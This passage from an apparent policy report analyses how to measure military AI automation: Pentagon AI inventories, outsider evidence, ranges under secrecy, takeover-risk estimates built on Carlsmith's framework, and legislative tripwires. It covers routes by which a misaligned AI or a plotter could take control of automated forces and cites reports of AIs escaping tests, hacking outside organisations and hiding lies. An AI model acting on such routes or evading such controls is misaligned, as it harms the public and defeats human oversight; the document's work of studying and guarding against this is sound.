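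The Pentagon's exemption comes from the Advancing American AI Act. But the *Statement on DoD's Compliance with M-24-10 and Transparency of AI Use* (2024), from the department's AI office (CDAO), describes an internal inventory in line with those other agencies have to keep. If the internal list has the same fields as the civilian ones, it names each system's supplier and, for high-impact systems in use, records whether there was an independent review and whether there is a fail-safe. Congress could ask for a version without the sensitive entries, which would cost far less than a new survey.

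OMB's rules for civilian agencies would be a good model for deciding what to remove. They allow an agency to leave out details that the law protects, but not to withhold an entry because it would reveal inefficiency or embarrass someone.

### What happened when the Pentagon counted its AI

The Pentagon has struggled to count its AI projects, so it is unclear how complete its internal inventory is. In 2020 the DoD Inspector General recommended a standard definition of AI and a central repository of projects. In April 2021 the Pentagon's Joint AI Center gave Congress a first count, which found AI-related work in 685 budget accounts. An account can cover several activities, so this was not a count of projects.

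GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2022) reports that the count of AI activities left out all classified work and everything paid for from operating funds. Officials said this was because the budget documents for this work weren't yet fully machine-readable. They couldn't estimate how many activities were missing, and they couldn't give a total for AI spending because AI has no budget line of its own.

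Only 135 of the 685 accounts appeared in the department's budget for information technology. The rules for that budget exempt technology embedded in weapons, which anyone tracking military automation needs to find. GAO also surveyed 39 organisations within the department and found no consistent way of defining or tracking AI, so one office might report a navigation aid that another considered ordinary software.

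GAO's public report leaves out how the Pentagon made its count and planned to improve it, because the department considered those details sensitive. Outsiders therefore can't repeat the count or judge whether a later one is comparable.

By August 2026 GAO had closed six of the report's seven recommendations. It closed the inventory recommendation because the Pentagon had produced a plan, so the closure doesn't mean that the inventory is complete. In its 2024 statement, the AI office was still describing work on an "initial list". The one still open concerns guidance on who is responsible for what, which officials expect to finish by April 2027.

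The problem goes beyond AI. In GAO's *Defense Research and Engineering* (2026), an official in the Pentagon's technology office estimates that the office's data cover only 70–80% of the armed services' technology projects. Officials there complained that the services respond slowly and don't seem to know everything in their own portfolios. Air Force officials disagreed, saying the office receives more data than it has the resources to analyse.

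Federal News Network reports that the Pentagon has been developing a database to track AI spending across the department. The database runs on Advana, a platform that collects data from 437 other systems. According to MeriTalk, an audit found inadequate security controls between Advana and those systems, so the next count may also have weaknesses.

All this makes it doubtful that anyone in the Pentagon has the true numbers and is withholding them. If no office has calculated a total, a leak can't reveal one. Poor records also increase the risk of a secret build-up, because an insider could leave an autonomous system off the list without anyone noticing, even people with every clearance.

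### Evidence outsiders can gather

Outsiders can collect some evidence without a government's help. Most of it concerns physical objects, but autonomy depends largely on software, which has few visible signs.

Wreckage is the best evidence of what a drone carried, as the investigation in Zaporizhzhia showed. But experts tend to examine the strangest wrecks first, so if 20 of the 50 they open contain an AI computer, that doesn't mean 40% of all the drones do. Investigators can also miss autonomy, because a drone that explodes on its target leaves less to study than one that crashes in a field. Even if the computer survives, its code may be encrypted.

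Satellite images are good for counting ships, aircraft and factory buildings, but poor at showing who controls them. China has converted old J-6 fighter jets into drones, which look much like the crewed version from above. An analyst counting J-6s at an airfield may therefore overestimate or underestimate how many are drones. The images also don't show whether the drones choose their own targets.

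Tenders and contracts can show what an army wants its software to do. Researchers at CSET, a centre at Georgetown, examined 343 AI-related contracts among more than 66,000 Chinese military purchase records from 2020. These records are unusually direct evidence of what Chinese units were buying, but they leave out secret purchases, which probably include the most advanced weapons. The records can also overstate how autonomous a system is, as sales material can.

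Outsiders can learn more from job advertisements about how automated a factory is than about how autonomous its weapons are. The Associated Press reported in 2024 that Russia's Alabuga drone plant had recruited young women from Africa through social media, which suggests that assembly there still required many workers. The number of advertisements is almost useless for judging autonomy, because twenty programmers can write targeting software for a million drones, and a company that advertises for a hundred may want them for unrelated work, such as payroll software.

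Published combat video overrepresents successful strikes, because those are the ones armies release, and it misses drones that no one can control in flight. Pilots record what their drones' cameras transmit, so a drone that sends no signal and destroys itself leaves no video. Footage can also make drones look more autonomous than they are. A box that follows a truck across the screen shows that software is tracking the truck, but an operator may have chosen the target.

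Lists of AI incidents have similar problems, because a tracker can count incidents that never happened. OECD's *UK Navy to Deploy AI-Powered System for Underwater Surveillance* (2025), an entry in an incident monitor, records a planned naval system as a hazard although nothing had gone wrong. In 2023 a US Air Force colonel's story about a simulated drone attacking its own operator spread around the world. DefenseScoop's *What the Pentagon can learn from the saga of the rogue AI-enabled drone thought experiment* (2023) explains that there had been no simulation and that the colonel said he "misspoke".

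Combining methods that fail in different ways is safer than relying on one. If an army advertises for a guidance computer and the same model turns up in wreckage a year later, the army has almost certainly fielded it. Outsiders would still not know what the computer is allowed to decide.

### Warnings that reach nobody

Missing data would matter most if a military AI had already begun to misbehave. Khursheed and Turner argue that reports of warning incidents inside classified programmes may not reach anyone who could act on them. For example, a drone in a secret test might continue an attack after its operator had cancelled it. The team might record a software fault, correct it and classify the report. The company that trained the AI, other users of the same model and the legislators who fund the programme might never find out.

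News of an incident at one civilian AI company can prompt another to look for problems of its own. The Star's *When AI goes rogue* (2026) reports that Anthropic, alarmed by attacks that involved its competitor OpenAI, reviewed its own systems and admitted that its models had broken into three outside organisations. Contractors in separate special access programmes might not know of each other's existence, in which case an incident at one would not prompt the other to check.

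Secrecy is a bigger obstacle if the warnings are small. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Q&A* (2026) predicts that people would probably lose control of AI gradually, without obvious alarms. Each incident might then look like an ordinary fault. Someone would have to compare many incidents to see the pattern, and special access rules exist to prevent such comparisons.

But several bodies can see inside classified programmes. By law, the Pentagon's inspector general may have access to whatever staff and materials the office considers necessary, and inspectors have examined Maven in a classified evaluation. Congressional committees control funding and receive reports on autonomous weapons, and the testing office sees weapons fail before most commanders use them. Some findings also become public. Eisner could write about the Pentagon's neglect of its AI guidelines because GAO published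 its October audit. Unnamed people told CNN about the false report on the Chinese ship several months after the event.

These bodies also have limits. The defence secretary can stop an inspector general's inquiry on national security grounds, though Congress has to be told. President Trump dismissed the Pentagon's inspector general in January 2025, and his administration has asked for a much smaller testing office. An inspector can also miss an incident that the unit involved has filed as routine maintenance.

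Ashley Deeks, a law professor, writes in Just Security's *The Double Black Box* that AI adds a second layer of obscurity to decisions that are already secret, because even the officials who make them may not fully understand how they were reached. Miller Center's *Losing public law values* makes a similar point about government lawyers, who can question a human policymaker but can't easily find out which factors an algorithm is using.

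The Pentagon may soon use AI to manage secrecy. *Pentagon launches pilot program that will use AI to manage sensitive information* (Lawrence, 2026) describes a trial that the department justifies by citing the "dysfunction" of its old classification procedures. Faster declassification would help outsiders, but if AI came to decide who may read an incident report, a misaligned system could influence whether anyone heard about its behaviour.

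Khursheed and Turner's argument is therefore strongest for special access programmes and for incidents that look trivial. It is also stronger for coups than for misaligned AI, because a president planning a coup could use his control over secrecy to keep inspectors away, while one who learned that a weapon was disobeying orders would want it fixed.

Publicity might not be enough either. *Will there be warning shots?*, from *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, describes the response to AIs that tried to escape in laboratory tests as "more or less, a collective shrug". A report needs to reach someone who has to respond. Congress could require the Pentagon to report every case of a weapon disobeying a command to the defence committees within a fixed time, and to publish only the yearly number. A published zero would be hard to interpret, but a sudden rise would give legislators outside the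 committees a reason to ask questions.

### Reporting a range

If part of a force is secret, a tracker can still calculate the lowest and highest shares that fit the evidence:

**Lowest share = units known to be autonomous ÷ all units**

**Highest share = (units known to be autonomous + unknown units + secret units) ÷ all units**

In this invented example, an army has 1,000 armed units and keeps the details of 200 of them secret. A unit is "autonomous" if it can attack without a person's approval.

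| Group | Units | Fewest that could be autonomous | Most that could be autonomous |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public, known to need approval | 740 | 0 | 0 |
| Public, known to be autonomous | 40 | 40 | 40 |
| Public, unknown | 20 | 0 | 20 |
| Secret | 200 | 0 | 200 |
| **Total** | **1,000** | **40 (4%)** | **260 (26%)** |

The tracker should report a range of 4–26%. The share among the 780 units with a known rating is 5%, but using that figure for all units would assume that the secret units resemble the public ones, and armies often keep a unit secret because it is unusual.

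More evidence can narrow the range. If a committee with access states that people must approve every attack by 120 of the secret units, the maximum possible number of autonomous units falls to 140, or 14%. Better data on the public units would narrow the range much less, since only 20 of them have unknown status.

Publishing the range also helps prevent readers from mistaking increased secrecy for reduced automation. If the army made 20 of its 40 known autonomous units secret, the lowest possible share would fall from 4% to 2% and the highest would stay the same, although the force hadn't changed. A tracker who published only the lower figure would report that automation had halved.

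With a tripwire at 11%, a range of 4–14% doesn't show whether the army has reached it. A legislature has to decide in advance which end of the range counts. If the low end counts, the army can postpone a response by classifying more units. If the high end counts, the army has a reason to disclose more, but the legislature will sometimes halt harmless purchases.

An inspector with access could settle the question by reporting only whether the share is above 11%, which would reveal very little to a foreign army. The answer's reliability would depend on how independent the inspector was and how accurate the army's records were.

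No such range could rule out a force large enough for a coup. A tripwire of 0.1% would be a single unit in this army, and the committee's statement would still leave 80 secret units unaccounted for. With a tripwire that low, someone with access has to check each secret unit and who commands it.

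## Turning the indicators into an estimate of takeover risk

Once a tracker has scored every indicator, using ranges where secrecy rules out exact figures, someone will ask for a single estimate of takeover risk. The rule for combining the scores can change that estimate more than any measurement error.

### Minimum, maximum or mean

Suppose a tracker scores an army from 0 to 1 on each of five indicators. A higher score means fewer people could obstruct a takeover.

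| Indicator | Score |
|---|---|
| Armed units that one account can send orders to | 0.9 |
| Armed units that can attack without a person | 0.3 |
| Weapons production that continues without workers | 0.1 |
| Maintenance that continues without mechanics | 0.2 |
| Targets that software selects | 0.6 |

The mean is 0.42, the minimum 0.1 and the maximum 0.9, so the same army can look hardly automated or almost fully automated depending on which figure is used.

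The mean lets a high score make up for a low one, but strength in one area seldom makes up for weakness in another. The minimum is the right rule for lasting independence from people, because a regime without workers needs every part of the chain to work. This army would run out of weapons however well its command network worked, and raising the network's score from 0.9 to 1 would not change that.

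Taking the maximum is right when an intruder needs only one badly guarded system, however well the others are guarded. Torges describes the extreme case, in which one hack, one insider or one misaligned system could turn a decisive share of a force against its own side.

*Quantifying Automation Risk in High-Automation AI Systems* (Srivastava and Sah, 2026) also takes the maximum. It scores an AI system on who decides (0 if a person does, 0.5 if a person approves, 1 if the system does), how hard it is for people to override the system, and how slowly they would detect a failure. The highest score becomes the system's automation level, because a high score on any one measure can allow unchecked harm. For example, if nobody notices a failure for an hour, a working override button doesn't help during that hour.

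Srivastava and Sah also appeal to the engineering principle of layered defences, but that principle seems to favour the minimum over the maximum. If three layers back each other up, harm gets through only when all three fail, so the strongest layer limits the risk. If a person really decides every shot a weapon fires, slow alarms don't make that weapon highly automated. The maximum makes more sense when the layers depend on one another, as they do if the person approving a strike sees only what the machine reports. Srivastava and Sah present a theory with civilian examples and say researchers should test how much the choice of rule matters.

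Most ways of seizing power need several things at once, and there is usually more than one way. A tracker can therefore score each route by its lowest indicator, and each outcome by its highest-scoring route. In the invented army, a plotter who wants to control weapons directly needs both the network (0.9) and weapons that attack without a person (0.3), so that route scores 0.3. A plotter who wants to deceive human crews needs the network (0.9) and software that selects the targets (0.6), so that route scores 0.6. The army therefore scores 0.6 for a coup and still 0.1 for lasting rule without workers, and reporting both scores is more useful than reporting 0.42.

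The 0.3 for direct control is an upper limit. If 90% of units are on the network and 30% can attack without a person, the share that does both could be anywhere from 20% to 30%, so it is better to measure that share directly than to calculate it from the other two figures.

None of these scores is a probability. A score of 0.6 for a coup doesn't mean that a coup has a 60% chance of happening, because the score leaves out whether anyone will attempt one.

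### From automation to probability

Estimating the probability of AI takeover also requires judging things the indicators don't measure, such as whether anyone will build an AI that seeks power. *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith 2022), first made public in April 2021, provides a framework for this. It concerns AI systems that outperform the best humans at tasks that bring power, such as hacking or military strategy, that make and carry out plans, and that understand how power would help those plans.

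He divides the path to catastrophe by 2070 into six steps. Each probability assumes that all the earlier steps have happened.

| Step | Estimate | All steps so far |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Building such systems becomes possible and affordable | 65% | 65% |
| 2. There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| 3. Safe systems are much harder to build than unsafe ones that look attractive to use | 40% | 21% |
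| 4. Some systems in use seek power and do over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
| **5. This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power** | **40%** | **5.4%** |
| 6. The result is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

Carlsmith asked readers to treat these numbers as very tentative, and said he would add a percentage point or two for scenarios that don't fit the steps. In a May 2022 note, he raised his total to more than 10% but gave no new figures for the individual steps.

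The first two estimates are the most out of date. Franzen (2026), in *Why I'm not worried about AI killing us all*, reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, thinks AI could take over the entire internet within 6 to 12 months. If that is even roughly right, systems that outperform the best human hackers are close. Setting the probabilities of steps 1 and 2 to 100% and leaving the others unchanged gives 10.4% for the first five steps, about twice the original figure.

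Military automation directly changes only step 5. Carlsmith writes that automated weapons, drones and factories seem much easier for a misaligned AI to control than equipment that needs human labour. Step 4 might also become more likely, since an AI has more reason to try if it expects to succeed. But that effect depends on what the AI wants, which we can't learn by counting weapons.

A tracker shouldn't raise the 40% merely because armies are automating. Carlsmith already allowed that much more of the world's infrastructure might be automated by the time such AI existed, so raising it would count the same development twice. The estimate should change only if automation is faster or slower than he assumed, but he didn't say how much he assumed.

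The six steps also leave out AI-enabled coups. Franzen worries less about AI killing everyone than about people using AI to oppress and kill others, and a president with obedient machines could do that without any AI seeking power. Such a coup would not depend on steps 3 and 4. It would require someone who wants to seize power, enough machines that obey him, and everyone else standing aside. The danger from military automation could therefore exceed the 5% estimate.

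### A worked update

Bayes' rule shows how much a new measurement should change a probability. It is simplest in terms of odds, which are the chance that something is true divided by the chance that it is false:

**New odds = old odds × likelihood ratio**

The likelihood ratio is the chance of getting this measurement if the claim is true, divided by the chance of getting it if the claim is false.

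Step 5 is the claim that power-seeking AI that has done great damage would go on to disempower humanity. Suppose inspectors find that more than 11% of a major power's armed units can attack without human involvement. Suppose also that the chance of this finding was 60% if the AI would succeed and 30% if it would fail. All three figures are invented. The likelihood ratio is 0.6 ÷ 0.3 = 2.

A 40% probability for the fifth step means odds of 0.4 ÷ 0.6 = 0.67. Doubling the odds gives 1.33, which is a probability of 57%. The probability that the first four steps all happen is 13.5%, so the estimate for all five rises from 5.4% to 7.7%. This assumes that the finding doesn't change the probability of the first four.

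If the inspectors had found less than 11%, the estimate should have fallen. The likelihood ratio would have been 0.4 ÷ 0.7 = 0.57, step 5 would have dropped to 28% and the total to 3.7%. Under Bayes' rule, if a high reading would raise the estimate, a low one must lower it.

| Likelihood ratio | Step 5 | First five steps, original estimates | First five steps, with 1 and 2 settled |
|---|---|---|---|
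| 1 (the finding is uninformative) | 40% | 5.4% | 10.4% |
| 1.2 | 44% | 6.0% | 11.6% |
| 2 | 57% | 7.7% | 14.9% |
| 5 | 77% | 10.4% | 20.0% |

The estimate ranges from about 5% to 20%, although the inspectors' finding is the same in every row. Even if step 5 were proven certain, the total would rise only 2.5-fold, to 13.5% or 26%, because the other steps would still be uncertain. Treating the first two steps as settled nearly doubles the estimate without any military data.

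The starting probability for step 5 matters too. A reader who finds Steckler's obstacles convincing might put it at 5% instead of 40%. The same finding, with a likelihood ratio of 2, would then nearly double the total, from 0.7% to 1.3%, but the reader would probably still not be worried.

Experts' overall estimates differ by more than the indicators could explain. Franzen reports that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, puts the chance of AI causing human extinction within a decade at more than 10%. *The Problem* (Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues, 2025) quotes two figures from the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton. He suggested 10% within 20 years as a reasonable number to give governments, but said in April 2024 that he actually thought the existential risk was more than 50%. These estimates cover different outcomes and periods, so a tracker can't average them. But Hinton's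 two figures alone differ fivefold, which is more than any change in the table's rows.

### Whether the unlikely steps compound

Steckler accepts that AI might overcome any one of the obstacles he describes, but he argues that it would have to overcome all of them, which makes the worst scenarios improbable by default. If a takeover requires five independent steps, each with a 30% chance of success, the chance that all five succeed is 0.3⁵, or 0.24% (about one in 400).

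The usual reply is that the steps share causes. A very capable AI would be better at hiding its aims, gaining trust and breaking into systems, and a race between great powers would push armies to hand more weapons over to AI at the same time. Suppose there is a 25% chance of a world like that, in which each step has a 90% chance of happening, and that each step has a 10% chance otherwise. Each step still has a 30% chance overall, because 0.25 × 0.9 + 0.75 × 0.1 = 0.3, but the chance of all five is now 14.8%.

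Another reply is that there are several routes to hard power, and Steckler himself lists three. Suppose each route needs five such steps, and the routes share only the kind of world they are in.

| | One route | Three routes |
|---|---|---|
| Steps are independent | 0.24% | 0.73% |
| Steps share a cause | 14.8% | 23.3% |

In this example, a shared cause raises the estimate for a single route about 60-fold, while two extra routes at most triple it. The disagreement is therefore mainly about how likely the later steps are once the first unlikely step has happened. The second step still has a 30% chance if the steps are independent, but a 70% chance if they share a cause, because the first step is then evidence that we are in the dangerous kind of world. With the shared cause, the remaining three steps have chances of 87%, 90% and 90% if each earlier step has happened.

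Carlsmith warns that people find it hard to make this adjustment, so they treat the steps as less connected than they are. He adds that a longer list of steps tends to produce a lower overall probability, since people are reluctant to give any step a very high one. But an argument with only one or two steps can hide how many things have to go right for the AI. Carlsmith also has a general doubt that supports Steckler's view. The whole story feels to him like "a very specific way things could go", and he thinks such predictions are usually wrong.

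Steckler's argument is strongest for obstacles that don't depend on how clever the AI is or how worried the generals are. If four of the five steps share a cause, but the fifth, perhaps building enough robots to launch and repair the weapons, has an independent 30% chance, the combined probability falls from 14.8% to 4.9%. The shell plant in Mesquite failed even though the Army badly wanted the shells and could pay for them, which suggests that such obstacles exist.

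One step can also make later ones less likely if the world grows more alert in the meantime, as Steckler expects. Carlsmith too expects early failures to serve as warnings, but he gives three reasons not to rely on them. First, developers may correct the behaviour without correcting its cause. If they penalise an AI for lying, for example, it may learn to tell only the lies that nobody detects. Second, more capable systems may give fewer warnings, because they can better predict what people would catch. Third, even when everyone recognises the problem, less cautious companies or governments may carry on. He compares this with climate change, where the first calculations of the greenhouse effect date from 1896.

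If each step has a 30% chance, 0.24% is probably too low, because competition that makes armies buy AI quickly also gives them less time to test it. The 14.8% estimate depends just as much on an assumption, the one-in-four chance of a dangerous world. A tracker's report should not lead with either figure. A list of the obstacles to takeover that would remain in a crisis would be more useful, and the indicators can help compile it.

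### Why the estimate will stay rough

Forecasters usually check their methods against past cases, but there has never been an AI takeover. Srivastava and Sah estimate that researchers would need more than 500 incidents, at least 75 of them involving little automation, to reliably detect whether high automation makes harm three times as likely. Researchers would also need to know how many systems ran without an incident. The 471 coup attempts that Singh studied are some help in judging when other units stand aside, but all of them relied on human soldiers.

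Working backwards from a single disaster doesn't solve the problem. In 2012 a software error cost the American trading company Knight Capital $440 million in 45 minutes. Srivastava and Sah divide that loss by the company's estimated maximum exposure of $500 million and by a 90% chance that a failure would do harm. They conclude that the software deployment had about a 98% chance of failing. But this treats the loss that occurred as the average loss to expect. The company might have installed new software a thousand times before without trouble. Similarly, one attempted AI takeover would prove that such attempts happen, but not how often.

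Near misses are a better source because there are more of them. Aviation has a confidential system for reporting them, and Srivastava and Sah suggest that organisations using AI should log failures that someone caught in time. They also point out that most AI incident databases don't record how automated the system was. If an army recorded the level of automation in its reports, analysts could eventually compare how often mistakes get past people at different levels. This comparison would cover ordinary mistakes, though, and a misaligned AI might behave well until it controlled enough weapons to take over.

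More capable AI could also lower the threshold, and counting weapons alone would not reveal this. In the earlier example, the threshold was fixed at 20% of firepower, the share rose by three points a year and the response took three years, so the tripwire was at 11%. If better AI lowers the threshold by two points a year, the threshold will be 14% by the time the response takes effect, so the tripwire has to be at 5%.

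People also start to manipulate a measure once something depends on it, a pattern known as Goodhart's law. If no account may control more than 50 drones, a general can open ten accounts and give one colonel all the passwords. If a person must approve every strike, a command can assign someone to approve them all without review. Both changes would improve the army's scores without making a coup any harder. Surprise inspections and planted errors are harder to manipulate than paperwork, but an army can train for those too.

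Whoever sets the thresholds may also weaken them. *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025) argues that governments haven't agreed on how much risk from AI is acceptable, so AI companies and AI safety organisations have taken over that decision. According to the paper, a supposed arms race and speculative existential risks skew how much risk these groups tolerate, which speeds up the adoption of military AI and lowers safety standards. If so, publishing a probability of takeover could backfire, for instance if a defence ministry cited it as a reason to get powerful AI before its rivals. This is a reason to have elected representatives set the thresholds, and to favour measures that would be worthwhile even if takeover proved impossible.

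### Tripwires tied to actions

A legislature can decide, without knowing whether the risk of takeover is 1% or 15%, that no single account should be able to fire a thousand weapons. Steckler, who thinks takeover unlikely, says many solutions to the immediate dangers of military AI would also reduce the more theoretical ones. People who disagree about the probability can therefore agree on a tripwire, provided the action it triggers makes sense to all of them.

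A single index is worse for this purpose. If the invented army connected its last armed units to the network, its score on that indicator would rise from 0.9 to 1. If its maintenance score fell from 0.2 to 0.1 in the same year, the mean would stay at 0.42 and trigger no warning, even though a plotter with the right account could now reach the whole force. A rise in the mean also wouldn't show what to fix.

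*Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* (Clymer, Duan and colleagues, 2025) addresses a similar problem in AI companies that automate their own research. Its threshold for automating most of that research resembles the human-removal test. A company reaches it when losing its AI agents would reduce productivity more than laying off half its software engineers and researchers. To anticipate this, the paper suggests tracking how much code AI writes by itself, whether it can do tasks that take people weeks, and how helpful staff find it. The paper proposes no specific metric for a more dangerous threshold, at which AI could rapidly improve to catastrophic capabilities with little computing power or human help.

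Clymer and colleagues call their thresholds "communication tools, not triggers for action", and want the safeguards in place before anyone reaches them. They note that most of these take more than two years to prepare. Armies need both preparation and triggers, because deliveries under a signed contract continue while a legislature debates whether to stop them. The indicators of AI research are still useful to a military tracker, because a sharp rise in them may mean that the thresholds for armies are falling. The legislature should then review its tripwires early.

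The loss-of-control playbook by Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025) offers a way to choose the actions. It concentrates on three things people can decide: where they use an AI system, what the system can affect there, and what it has permission to do. The playbook doesn't estimate the risk, and it sets aside AI's capabilities and inclinations because researchers understand them too poorly. It names the military as an example of a high-stakes setting and recommends giving a system only the permissions its task requires.

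Stix and colleagues also describe a "state of vulnerability", in which AI systems have, or could get, enough access and ability to cause a loss of control as soon as misalignment or an ordinary malfunction sets it off. They think society will probably reach this state unless it carefully manages the pressure to use AI more widely, and that it would then have to prevent a disaster indefinitely. That would be hard because even a 1% chance of disaster each year (an invented figure) adds up to about 40% over 50 years. A tripwire that limits access protects against both misalignment and malfunctions.

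Nuclear command provides models for some of the actions. Torges identifies three kinds of safeguard that armies could adopt for AI. Authentication ensures that machines act only on genuine orders. Containment limits how much of the force any one node can reach and keeps the machines from all sharing the same weakness. Checks on the orders themselves require more than one party to approve the use of force, or let those lower in the chain of command refuse on narrow grounds such as illegality.

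The tripwires below are examples. Apart from the 0.1%, which comes from the history of coups, the values are invented.

| Tripwire | Action fixed in advance | Likely false alarm |
|---|---|---|
| One account or supplier can make more than 0.1% of armed units attack when nobody at the unit can refuse | Deliveries to those units stop until the army has divided them among several accounts and requires two independent approvals for each order | The count includes ships' defensive guns, which are no use for seizing a capital |
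| In an exercise, officers approve more than a fifth of the false targets that inspectors have planted | The software loses permission to add targets until analysts check each one against evidence from another source | Inspectors planted too few false targets, or unusually difficult ones |
| An armed patrol force could still do half its normal work 30 days after everyone left | The army may not retire the crewed units that could replace the force or stop it | The test left fuel suppliers at work, or the force stocked up on spare parts beforehand |

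Inspectors can prevent some false alarms by planting more false targets. Suppose officers miss 10% of false targets on average, which is within the limit. If inspectors plant only ten, there is a 7% chance that the officers will miss three or more and set off the alarm. If inspectors plant 50, the chance of missing more than a fifth falls to about 1%.

But false alarms will happen. If each of the three tripwires goes off by mistake in 5% of years, there is a 79% chance of at least one false alarm within a decade. Most alarms may be false. If a real danger arises in one year out of 100 and a tripwire detects it 90% of the time, only about 15% of that tripwire's alarms would be real.

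The action therefore has to be reasonable even when the danger is probably not there. Pausing deliveries for three months would be reasonable, but disbanding the unit wouldn't. Stix and colleagues worry about "crying wolf", and they distinguish between deviations that are easy to contain, disasters that are very costly to contain, and permanent disasters. Specifying which of these an alarm concerns makes it less likely to lose the public's trust. A legislature could also require a short public explanation after each false alarm and a vote on any change to the tripwire, instead of leaving such changes to the army.

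Torges expects commanders to welcome authentication and containment, which protect their control from outsiders, but often to resist a second approval, which limits their own power. Requiring a second approval usually depends on the commander's agreement. A president planning a coup would have the most reason to refuse, so the law should require it.
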